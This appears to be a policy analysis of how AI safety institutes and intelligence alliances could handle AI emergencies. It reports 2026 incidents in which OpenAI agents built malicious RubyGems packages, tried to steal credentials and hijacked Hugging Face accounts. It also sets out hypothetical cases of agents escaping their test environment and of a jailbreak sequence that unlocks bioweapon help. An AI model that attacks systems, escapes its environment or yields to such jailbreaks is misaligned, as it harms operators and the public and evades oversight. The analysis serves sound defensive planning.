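The civilian network has adopted some of the same security framing. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, ministers said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team that works with the interior ministry to study criminal misuse. But the institute has continued to publish test results, including those for Mythos Preview, so a body can treat AI as a security problem without making its work secret.

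### Looking for an enemy

The habit of looking for an adversary can mislead officials. In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into American military computers. Some of the traffic came through the United Arab Emirates, and defence officials feared that Iraq was responsible. The FBI eventually traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old in Israel.

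With AI agents, there may be no human culprit. On 11 May 2026, hundreds of suspicious packages began to appear on RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. A member of its security team called this a "major malicious attack", and the site suspended new accounts. Two days later, *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government* (Edwards, 2026), an analysis for the security company Socket, found that the packages were copying meeting calendars and agendas from three London councils, most of them already public.

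Edwards considered several explanations, including an automated scraper that was using the site for storage, which turned out to be close to the truth. But he also saw signs of a skilled attacker. He thought small details of the code suggested an experienced programmer, and that the attacker was using three access keys in order to keep going if RubyGems cancelled one. He thought the attacker might be demonstrating what they could do to government systems.

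Four months later, researchers at the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety non-profit, concluded that OpenAI's agents had made the packages. OpenAI confirmed this and said the agents had been carrying out "benign tasks", according to The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. A person who uses three keys has probably thought about getting caught, but a model may write the same code because it has seen many examples of it. Clues that investigators use to profile human attackers can therefore mislead them about agents. One agent had labelled its own code a "malicious crawler" (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*). A GCHQ analyst who found that label beside the name of a London council would have had good reason to suspect a hostile state.

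OpenAI's description is also too generous, because the agents tried to steal users' credentials through a previously unknown flaw. Their harmless task doesn't excuse that conduct or the company that ran them. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, made a similar point about the July attack on Hugging Face. He said it was wrong to describe the AI as simply acting on its own, because people had decided to switch off safeguards. If investigators look only for a foreign enemy, they could overlook a careless developer.

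But civilians made these mistakes about RubyGems, so the mistakes can happen without an alliance. Hugging Face also guessed wrongly at first. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company assumed that an outside attacker was using either a model with its safeguards defeated or one that anyone could download. The error did little damage. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and advised users to replace their access tokens, all of which made sense whoever was responsible.

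An AI emergency may also involve a real adversary. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercial model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. AI testers without intelligence support might have spent days looking for a fault in the model's training.

A wrong guess about the cause matters most when governments are deciding whether to accuse someone or retaliate. A government cannot take back an attack on a foreign server as easily as Socket could correct a blog post. Intelligence agencies and armed forces can carry out such attacks, so a wrong guess is more dangerous when they make it. In 1998 the FBI found the teenagers before anyone retaliated, but that took more than three weeks, and the emergency in the invented case lasts only two weeks.

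### When allies make the same mistake

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American, British and Australian intelligence agencies all believed that the country had chemical or biological weapons. After investigators failed to find the expected stockpiles, official inquiries in all three countries found that the agencies had relied partly on the same poor sources.

The best-known source was an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball. He told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The Germans passed his claims to their allies, and American and British assessments used them. But the Germans did not let the CIA question him until 2004, so until then the Americans relied on reports of interviews they could not repeat. He later admitted he had invented the story.

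Robin Butler, who led the main British inquiry into the intelligence, found that the agencies had relied too heavily on Iraqi dissidents. By the time he reported, the agencies had withdrawn claims about recent production of biological agents because they were unreliable, according to a summary from the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

In September 2002, secrecy kept a British intelligence report on the production of chemical and biological weapons from the people best able to judge it. Brian Jones and his team, the defence ministry's specialists in such weapons, questioned how certain the government's public dossier sounded. Their superiors believed that the intelligence report, which came from a new source, justified the certainty, but the team was not allowed to read it. *The Report*, published by John Chilcot's inquiry in 2016, quotes Butler's conclusion that hardly anyone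 with the technical knowledge to assess this intelligence had seen it. The agency that issued the intelligence report withdrew it in July 2003.

The engineer at UK AISI could easily end up in Jones's position. Officials might tell her that an intercept she hasn't seen proves a foreign service is directing the agents, and ask her to drop her theory about a fault in the model.

Australia's experience before the Iraq War shows how far allies can disagree when they share sources. It relied heavily on intelligence that other countries had collected, but its two assessment agencies formed their own views, according to The Strategist's *Revisiting the Flood report on the anniversary of the Iraq War*. A statement published by the Parliament of Australia reports that a parliamentary committee found the agencies more cautious than their American and British partners, but thought they might still have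 overstated the threat. Dawn quotes Philip Flood, who led a separate Australian inquiry, as saying that Australia "shared in the allied intelligence failure".

The two Australian agencies also came to disagree. Both described the evidence as patchy until mid-September 2002. The Defence Intelligence Organisation then remained sceptical, while the Office of National Assessments, which advised the prime minister, suddenly became more confident. The Strategist's *Iraq lessons learned* recounts that the committee suspected the office was responding, perhaps unconsciously, to "policy running strong".

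Common sources therefore help explain why all three countries were wrong, but not why some analysts were so confident. According to a review in the CIA's journal, the Butler inquiry found "a measure of groupthink" but criticised the analysis much less severely than the US Senate's intelligence committee did.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, a civilian body outside the alliance, corrected one error quickly. In February 2003 the United States gave it documents that supposedly showed Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. About a month later, the agency told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic. Its experts could check them because they had copies, but they had no access to Curveball's interviews.

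Intelligence agencies have since tried to improve. A 2004 law requires American agencies to test their conclusions against alternatives, and their analytic standards require them to describe the quality of their sources. The AI institutes also share sources. If UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, had a hidden fault, testers in London and Tokyo might get the same wrong answer and take it as confirmation. But anyone can examine Inspect's code, so an outsider might find the fault.

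In the hypothetical case, the developer's summary of its logs could mislead both intelligence officers and civilians. Ministers should ask whether anyone has seen the full logs before counting three matching national assessments as three pieces of evidence.

### Keeping a flaw secret in order to use it

Intelligence agencies break into computers as part of their work, so they have a reason to keep some software flaws secret. The NSA found one in Microsoft's Windows, built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it, and reportedly kept the flaw from Microsoft for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained the tool, and the NSA apparently warned Microsoft after learning of the theft.

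| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a fix |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May | WannaCry spreads by means of EternalBlue |

WannaCry, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, disrupted about a third of the health service trusts in England. NSA's secrecy was one of several causes. Many organisations had not installed the fix, and NSA had never intended to release its tool. But if NSA had reported the flaw years earlier, organisations would have had far more than two months to repair their systems.

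In November 2017 the White House published the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, its rules for deciding when to tell a manufacturer about a flaw in a product. An agency that finds an unknown flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA, and the other agencies have five working days to respond. If the agencies disagree and can't settle the matter through discussion, a board drawn from several departments decides. The board considers how many people use the product, whether an enemy is likely to find the same flaw, and how valuable the flaw is for spying. If it chooses disclosure, the government aims to tell the manufacturer within seven working days. The board normally meets once a month but can meet sooner if the need is urgent.

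**An alliance can make disclosure harder.** US rules allow agreements with foreign partners to restrict what the government discloses. If GCHQ gave NSA details of a flaw on condition that it stayed secret, NSA might be unable to tell the manufacturer. In 2018, GCHQ publicly described Britain's similar process for deciding whether to disclose flaws.

Frontier models make this conflict of interest worse. If NSA uses Mythos in operations against adversaries, as Chatham House says it reportedly does, it may want to preserve the same abilities that the port operator needs to guard against. Suppose investigators discover an instruction that reliably gets the suspect model to break into computer systems with expert skill. The developer needs to know about the instruction to block it, but an intelligence agency might want to keep using it. It is unclear whether the American rules cover this, because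 they were written for ordinary hardware and software.

NSA does report serious flaws. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about one in the way Windows checks digital certificates, and publicly took credit. The US government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten that it had considered in earlier years. It did not say how many it kept secret, so outsiders can't work out what proportion it disclosed. The case for keeping a flaw secret is also weaker in an emergency if agents are already using it, because secrecy then protects very little.

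### Late warnings and findings nobody can check

Outsiders identified the RubyGems agents because the evidence was public. The Nightingale Collective compared the packages with files from an earlier incident, in which OpenAI agents had turned a German wiki into a message board. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, agents accessed 49 of the same files in both incidents, and 1,397 packages mentioned a retrieval tool that the wiki agents had also used. RubyGems could not determine for itself whether AI agents had made the packages.

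The developer needed outside help too. OpenAI's employees realised its agents were responsible only after the Collective had found out, according to people quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Another independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later discovered that the agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, almost two months before the main attack. He thinks spotting this in May could have prevented what followed. This cannot be confirmed, but he could not have made the argument if an intelligence agency had classified the evidence.

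**Some details are dangerous to publish.** WannaCry came only 28 days after the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue. The RubyGems packages tried to steal keys through a flaw that the site did not fix until July, so a full public account in May might have helped criminals. Companies and independent researchers often keep such details private only until a fix is ready, which does not prevent anyone from issuing a warning in the meantime.

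Strict controls on harmful material can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the July attack, commercial frontier models refused because the logs contained real attack code. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. A Five Eyes agency might have hesitated to use a Chinese model, even on an isolated computer.

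**Secret agencies can still warn the public.** In December 2021 a serious flaw became public in Log4j, a free component of many business systems. National agencies issued their first warnings within days, and cyber agencies from all the Five Eyes countries published joint technical advice on 22 December, less than two weeks after the disclosure. The joint advice was detailed and useful, but a similar delay would last for most of the emergency in the invented case. A hospital would be better off with a short national warning on Wednesday and the full version later.

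Governments released much more sensitive material before Russia invaded Ukraine. In December 2021 American officials gave journalists satellite images and an estimate that Moscow might use up to 175,000 troops. In January 2022 Britain named a former Ukrainian MP it believed Russia was considering as a leader in Kyiv. On 3 February the US government said that Russia was planning a fake video to justify an attack. So leaders can make intelligence public before a crisis if they want to badly enough.

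But the public still had to take much of it on trust. When a reporter asked for evidence of the planned video, the State Department's spokesman cited the government's decision to declassify the information and offered no independent proof. The broader warning proved right when Russia invaded three weeks later.

People may be willing to act on an AI warning without proof if the action is easy and does little harm should the warning be wrong. A port operator, for example, can reset its passwords in an afternoon. A payments company would want much better evidence before shutting down its servers, as would a developer before withdrawing a model from every customer.

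**A civilian institute may be easier to spy on.** In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft traced to China read the email of Gina Raimondo, then head of the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. An institute that held a working method for bypassing a frontier model's safeguards would be an obvious target. Intelligence agencies generally protect their secrets better, but the NSA lost its EternalBlue exploit. The risk of theft is a good reason to store the most dangerous methods on a secure network, but not to keep the safety advice there too.

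### Which costs come from secrecy itself?

Suppose UK AISI investigates the three intrusions alone and keeps every finding secret. This hypothetical separates the drawbacks of secrecy from those of the alliances' purpose.

| Cost | Would UK AISI's secrecy cause it too? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators assume an enemy | Less likely | Purpose |
| Allies repeat an error | Yes, if they rely on the same source | Shared sources, made worse by secrecy |
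| Officials keep a flaw in order to use it | Probably not | Purpose |
| Victims hear too late | Yes | Secrecy |
| Outside scientists cannot check the findings | Yes | Secrecy |

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is some evidence for the last two rows. It kept the wiki incident to itself for a time, though no alliance made it do so. Putting civilians in charge would therefore not be enough to get a warning to the hospital supplier. The institute would also have to write one that the supplier was allowed to read.

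Intelligence and military alliances can keep information secret for longer because of their purpose. If UK AISI withheld details to protect a developer from copycat attacks, it could publish them once the developer had fixed the model. If NSA withheld them to protect an intercept, it might want to keep using the same source for years, and an engineer who could have spotted a mistake would have to wait just as long to see them. The alliances' purpose also affects how other countries receive a warning, since Chinese officials may take one from NSA as evidence of spying.

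The division is less clear in Britain, where GCHQ both breaks into foreign networks and, through the National Cyber Security Centre, advises hospitals on protecting theirs. If UK AISI gave the centre a newly discovered flaw, the centre would want hospitals to fix it, while colleagues elsewhere in GCHQ might want time to use it first.

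## Can the institutes and the alliances be combined, and which suits which emergency?

The institutes know how to test AI models and the alliances know how to handle secrets, so an obvious way to get both skills is to combine them. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this since 2024. The proposals differ mainly on who belongs in the inner group, and few explain what anyone would do in the first two days of an emergency.

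### Small circles inside larger ones

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes three circles of cooperation. Members of the smallest would work in secret to study the threats from hostile states using AI and from models that had escaped human control, and to develop countermeasures. They would also train dangerous models on purpose, partly to learn how to detect an enemy doing the same. The second circle would include the countries that supply chips and computing power and the wider community of AI institutes. China could join it after setting up its own institute. The third would be open to everyone else and would rely on scientific reports and technical discussion.

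Zelikow and colleagues would build the smallest circle around the American and British institutes, and they warn that extending it to all of Five Eyes "should not be an automatic reflex". Because Five Eyes grew out of intercepting messages, they would choose members afresh while drawing on its experience of building trust and catching spies. They also lean towards civilian leadership. They argue that security rules such as American arms-export law are bound to obstruct multinational work, and that the best AI researchers come from many countries and need to believe that their work protects more than one.

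That is a good argument for putting civilians in charge, but the American and British core has proved shaky, as the 2026 dispute over access showed. Zelikow and colleagues themselves recall the breakdown in nuclear cooperation between the two countries after the Second World War. Congress cut it off in 1946, and the two governments did not fully restore it until 1958.

A month before that paper, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published a plan for the network itself. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggests three tiers of membership.

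| Tier | Who | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute | Vote, lead working groups, use all shared resources |
| Associate | Countries whose work on AI safety is just beginning | Join working groups, use some resources |
| Observer | Other countries, companies, universities, international bodies | Give expert advice on particular projects |

A small secretariat would run the network, probably with permanent British and American members and one to three rotating members. It might include a clearing house for information, with secure procedures like those national financial intelligence units use to alert one another to suspicious payments. Some members could find it hard to accept China's government, so Adan and colleagues suggest admitting particular Chinese researchers or university centres as associates or observers.

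Under one proposed restriction, methods for testing national security risks might go only to institutes whose governments already share intelligence and have the right infrastructure. This would matter a good deal in an emergency, and in practice it would create a fourth tier above the core members. Japan, for example, could vote and lead a working group but might not see how British testers had got a model to break into a port.

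Both plans group countries before an emergency by what they can contribute or how far their allies trust them, but during one it matters more which countries have been hit and which hold the evidence. A secretariat with a duty officer would be a real improvement on today's network, but it would also need a rule for bringing in an observer or non-member country the same day its technicians find something relevant.

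### An emergency role for the network

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) takes up Wilkinson and colleagues' March proposal for rapid-response teams. It was written for middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China, when most governments could not use the models that worried them. The article concedes that the institute network is "not designed for political action" but recommends that governments strengthen it so that members can share threat information and support cross-border teams. The network would draw on existing connections between cyber and intelligence agencies, which already issue joint guidance.

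The article also suggests Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as hosts for private diplomatic channels in a crisis. Switzerland and Singapore would be useful because neither belongs to Five Eyes or NATO, so an official in Beijing might take a call from there more calmly. The teams are the weak point, because the article does not say who would command them, whether they could read secrets or how they would get the developer's logs.

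*Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026), published by the American legal website Just Security, is more specific about speed. It responds to events that began in December 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok started producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people, including children. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain's media regulator opened an investigation, French authorities raided the Paris offices of X, and Brazil's chief prosecutor set a five-day deadline. xAI then blocked such images only in places where they were illegal.

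The article proposes a standing Rapid Response Network that would link the institutes of Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, India and Canada, and would also include China. Members would have to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crossed a border. Governments would also sign notification agreements, comparable to nuclear hotlines, that would legally require a country receiving an alert to respond as far as its own laws allowed. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime offers a precedent, since it requires each member country to keep a contact point open day and night for police requests.

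A 48-hour deadline would suit the invented case, since the Japanese would have heard from London or Washington by Thursday. But the Grok images were public, so regulators in every country could already see the harm. The invented case is difficult because the decisive evidence is commercial or secret. A duty on institutes to report would not help while only the developer knew of a breach, as happened with the Medicare portal. The duty would also have to exempt intercepts, because no intelligence agency would accept a rule that sent them to Beijing. Harms cross borders so often that the network would also need a severity threshold, or its duty officers would receive more reports than they could handle.

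### Promises made in advance

In the three exercises RAND ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of fifteen to twenty senior officials played ministers facing a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks. They wanted help from other countries, but found that international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. Without agreed triggers, they spent time debating what kind of event they were facing.

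Chatham House therefore recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements, which officials draft before an emergency and keep ready. Similar preparation helped after the nuclear accident at Chernobyl in April 1986. The International Atomic Energy Agency had already written guidelines on warning neighbours about a release of radiation, and governments used them as the basis for a treaty on early notification, which they adopted five months after the accident. The treaty came too late for the people living downwind of Chernobyl, so a ready draft is much less useful than an agreement already in force. But it may be the best that governments can manage while they cannot agree on binding rules.

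Allies most need Washington to promise them access to models. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) summarises a paper by the computer scientists Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, who recommend that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts. A contract with a developer gave no protection in June 2026, when the developer had to obey its own government. Woodward and Rogoyski also want Britain to run frontier models on its own soil, as protection against a "foreign kill switch", and to record the possible loss of access in its national risk register.

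Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and it covers the models that defenders use every day. A guarantee for investigators would also have to cover logs and model versions without safeguards. Any guarantee also depends on the government that gives it keeping its word. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest one reason why Washington might. When Europeans feared that the United States could deny them the GPS signal, they paid for their own satellite system, and allies who lose access to AI without explanation may do the same. That threat is real but slow to take effect, so it would hardly affect a decision that an American official had to make in one afternoon.

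Britain could offer its testing of AI models in return. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and American developers and officials presumably want that to continue. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Britain is also considering a law that would require companies to report serious AI incidents. If the law applied to any company selling in Britain, the British government would no longer have to wait for the US government to tell it about such incidents.

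Other proposals would take much longer. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how the institute network could grow into an international agency that checks whether countries follow agreed safeguards. He would add a registry of advanced chips and audits of large data centres, which would help investigators in an emergency work out where copies of a large model could be running. Belfield expects all this to take years or decades. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, wants Britain to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek global rules against loss of control of AI, and stresses that both the United States and China would need to agree.

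### Britain's National Cyber Security Centre

The National Cyber Security Centre has combined secret and public work since October 2016. The British government formed it from GCHQ's information security branch, the national computer emergency team and some smaller units, and kept it inside GCHQ. Its main office is in a London business district, so company staff can attend meetings without entering a spy agency's headquarters. In the year to August 2025, it handled 204 incidents it considered nationally significant, more than twice as many as the year before.

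The centre's free Early Warning service automates the job of a tear-line. An organisation registers its internet addresses, and the centre alerts it when any of them shows signs of an intrusion. Some of the data comes from sources unavailable to the public. The hospital supplier in the invented case would learn that a particular machine was in contact with a suspicious server, without needing to know how anyone had found out.

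The centre also has thresholds of the kind that RAND's players lacked. Since 2018 it has sorted cyber incidents into six categories, from an attack on an individual to a national emergency, and each category determines who takes charge. An AI emergency would fit this scale awkwardly, because an institute can discover something frightening about a model before anyone has attacked anything. But adding to a scale that officials already use would be easier than inventing one during a crisis.

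The centre is also good at using outsiders. After Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old independent researcher, stopped WannaCry, the centre published on its website his account of how he had done it. Three months later the FBI arrested him in Las Vegas over malicious software he had helped write years earlier. British newspapers reported that GCHQ had known before he flew that the Americans were investigating him. If that is true, GCHQ had a reason not to warn him, since doing so would have betrayed an ally's confidence. But the story might still make other researchers hesitate to call the centre.

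Hutchins's case is a small example of the conflict between defending the public and serving an intelligence agency. When GCHQ finds a software flaw and its experts cannot agree on whether to disclose it, the decision can go up to the centre's chief executive. This puts a defender in a strong position, but the chief executive answers to the director of GCHQ, and outsiders see very few of the decisions.

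Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand keep their national cyber centres inside their signals intelligence agencies. NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* identifies New Zealand's centre as part of the Government Communications Security Bureau. The United States divides the work between NSA and the civilian agency CISA. Germany's cyber security office descends from the code-making branch of its foreign intelligence service, but has reported to the interior ministry since 1991. Germans who want companies to report their failures candidly tend to value the office's separation from the intelligence service.

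Applied to AI, the British model could mean placing a few testers from UK AISI permanently inside the centre, with clearances, while the institute stayed in its civilian ministry. The testers could read an intercept and tell a colleague at the institute which experiment to run, without saying why. The staff exchanges that Britain and Canada plan to explore could extend this arrangement to a second country. Germany or Japan would need a different arrangement, perhaps a liaison officer in each agency.

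### Three invented emergencies

If allied governments combined the best of these ideas, the institute most familiar with the suspect model would lead the technical work. Secrets would stay in alliance channels, and cleared testers would carry questions back and forth. National cyber agencies would issue the warnings. Japan and other trusted countries would join by prior agreement, and Washington would already have promised its allies access to suspect models and the relevant logs.

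The tables below score how much of what the affected countries need a body could provide within two days, where 2 means most of it, 1 means part of it, and 0 means little or nothing. The scores are estimates based on what the three bodies are known to have, and a well-informed reader could reasonably differ by a point on many of them. They also overrate the combined design, which exists only on paper and so has never been tested in an emergency.

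#### A hostile state attacks hospitals

On a Monday, patient records become unreadable at hospitals in Britain, Canada and the United States. Officers of a hostile state are using an AI model to find their way through each hospital's network. Anyone can download the model, and the officers run it on their own machines. All three countries belong to Five Eyes, NATO and the AI institute network, so membership does not affect the scores.

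| Need | Institute network | Five Eyes | NATO | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and logs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sharing findings | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| People and computing power | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Joint assessment | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Warnings | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The institutes can download the model and test it, but the attackers have the logs. Intelligence agencies might intercept some of the traffic or break into a machine. Even the combined design scores only 1 here, because a hostile state will not hand over its records and nobody can rely on stealing them in time. No developer can switch the model off either. RAND's players faced this problem in the second half of their exercise, when a freely downloadable model replaced one whose developer they could pressure.

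Five Eyes does well on everything else. Its agencies can exchange intercepts the same night, have long experience working out which state is behind an attack, and already advise hospitals through their cyber security branches. The institutes would mainly add people, such as testers who could tell the agencies what the model is likely to try next. That would be useful, but hospitals would probably manage without it.

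NATO is more valuable than its scores indicate, because the five needs cover understanding an attack and warning people, while NATO's strength is in deciding what to do about the attacker. If patients died, the three governments would want 29 others to support any response, and only NATO can arrange that.

#### A company's agents act without permission

An American developer is training a new model when some of its agents leave their test environment without being told to and start running on servers in Australia, Germany and Japan. The server owners notice unusual bills, but the developer does not yet know that the agents have left.

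| Need | Institute network | Five Eyes | NATO | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and logs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sharing findings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| People and computing power | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Joint assessment | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Warnings | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Of the three victims, one belongs to Five Eyes, another to NATO, and all three to the AI institute network, although Germany takes part only through the EU. The network's testers are also the most likely to recognise what the agents are doing, since they have spent months reading transcripts of agents that misbehaved in tests. The network's score of 2 for people is tentative because no government has promised to lend its testers.

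The network scores 1 on access to the model and logs because some of its members could ask the developer for help, and the EU's AI Office may be able to require it if the model is on sale in Europe. This model is still in training, so a lawyer might dispute that power. Five Eyes scores 0. Washington could obtain the logs, but no Five Eyes rule would require it to share them with Australia. The combined design includes an American promise of access but scores only 1, since a worried White House could suspend the promise as quickly as it suspended access in June.

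Intelligence agencies could contribute to a joint assessment by ruling out the involvement of a foreign intelligence service. They should not lead the assessment, because they would spend the first day looking for such involvement. Combining the institutes and the alliances adds more here than it did for the hospitals. The institute network can explain the agents but cannot warn the owners of other servers. The national cyber agencies can issue those warnings if someone tells them what to look for.

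#### An institute makes a dangerous discovery

On a Thursday, Singapore's institute finds that a model sold worldwide can give a person with modest training serious help with making a biological weapon. The model refuses ordinary requests, but a particular sequence of questions gets around its safeguards. No one is known to have been harmed.

| Need | Institute network | Five Eyes | NATO | Combined |
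|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and logs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sharing findings | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| People and computing power | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Joint assessment | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Warnings | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Here a civilian body outside both alliances has the secret, which is the reverse of the usual problem. If it emails the questions to nine other institutes, one careless recipient could do enormous harm. Five Eyes networks are secure enough to carry them, but Singapore is not a member, and UKUSA was written for intercepts. Sending them to all of NATO would be reckless. The combined design scores 2 because Singapore would have agreed in advance on a secure route to one or two partners, probably London and Washington.

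Testers can confirm within hours that the model gives the answers, but not that the answers work. For that, governments need biologists who know how such weapons are made, most of whom work in defence laboratories with high clearances. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States have a separate agreement on research into biological defence, and NATO has specialists in detecting attacks and cleaning up after them, so both alliances get a point for people. Laboratory experiments would take weeks, so governments would have to act on an informed guess, and no design gets more than 1 for the assessment.

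The most urgent warning goes to one company, the developer, and institutes are used to telling developers about weaknesses. If the developer blocks the questions that afternoon, the immediate danger largely passes. It can also search its logs for anyone who has already asked them, but outsiders would have to trust its answer. Companies that make DNA to order should hear next, so that they can watch for certain purchases. A public announcement on Thursday would mainly show would-be attackers where to look.

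All of this changes if anyone can download the model. Zelikow and colleagues point out that such a release is irreversible, so blocking the questions would achieve nothing. Governments would have to concentrate on the DNA suppliers and on watching for people who try to build the weapon, and intelligence agencies, otherwise marginal to the response, would become central.

### What governments would have to settle beforehand

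The combined design scores well partly because it assumes answers to four questions that the published proposals mostly leave open.

**Who writes the tear-line, and how fast?** The agency that owns the secret has to write it, because it knows what would expose the source. But an intelligence analyst may cut the one technical detail that would help, so a cleared tester should work on it too. The American limit for urgent requests is 24 hours. Two hours would be a better target for a first version, which is achievable if agencies agree in advance on facts they will normally release, such as which accounts the attackers used and what victims should change. Server addresses are harder to release, because an address can reveal whose traffic an agency was reading. Recipients without clearances also need to know how far they may pass the text on. Cyber response teams already use the Traffic Light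 Protocol for this, a set of colour labels that runs from red, for named recipients only, to clear, for anyone.

Any government whose country has a victim, and any institute with a serious finding, should be able to call a joint analysis without the others' permission. NATO's Article 4 lets any member call for consultations this way, and members have not abused it. A false alarm would take up an evening for a dozen people. Nobody should be able to veto the call, though each government would still decide what to share. Developers should also be able to call a joint analysis, because they may be the first to notice that something is wrong. The rules should name the institute that leads, or London and Washington could lose a day arguing about it.

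**Which uncleared experts are admitted?** Vetting takes far too long for an emergency, so governments would have to arrange the work around people who will never have a clearance. The simplest arrangement is to use two rooms. An unclassified room would hold the model, the logs and the victims' evidence, and would be open to anyone, of any nationality, on a list that governments have agreed in advance. The intercepts would stay in a classified room. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* covers the risks of giving outside evaluators access and warns against letting security concerns obstruct safety-critical work.

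The list should not exclude people with questionable pasts. Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry, might well have failed a vetting interview in 2017 because of his. The developer's engineers belong in the unclassified room too, but they should answer questions there and leave the conclusions to others. Their employer's lawyers will want a promise that regulators cannot use what the engineers say. Zelikow and colleagues' proposal would partly address this concern. The body that evaluates threats would protect companies' secrets and keep its distance from regulators, but would still pass on what regulators need.

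In each emergency, one government should be responsible for warning non-members, because if the duty is shared, a country such as Indonesia may get no warning at all. The most natural choice is the government whose institute leads the analysis. Its cyber agency should send the tear-line, the version of the warning cleared for wider release, to every national response team it can reach. Players in RAND's exercise found specific advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad warning, so the text should tell a hospital or a port what to do immediately.

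Chinese officials may distrust a warning from an intelligence agency, so the developer or Singapore's institute could send it instead, with a copy to the new American–Chinese channel for AI incidents. Governments would have to choose the sender before the emergency and ask Chinese officials which one they would believe.
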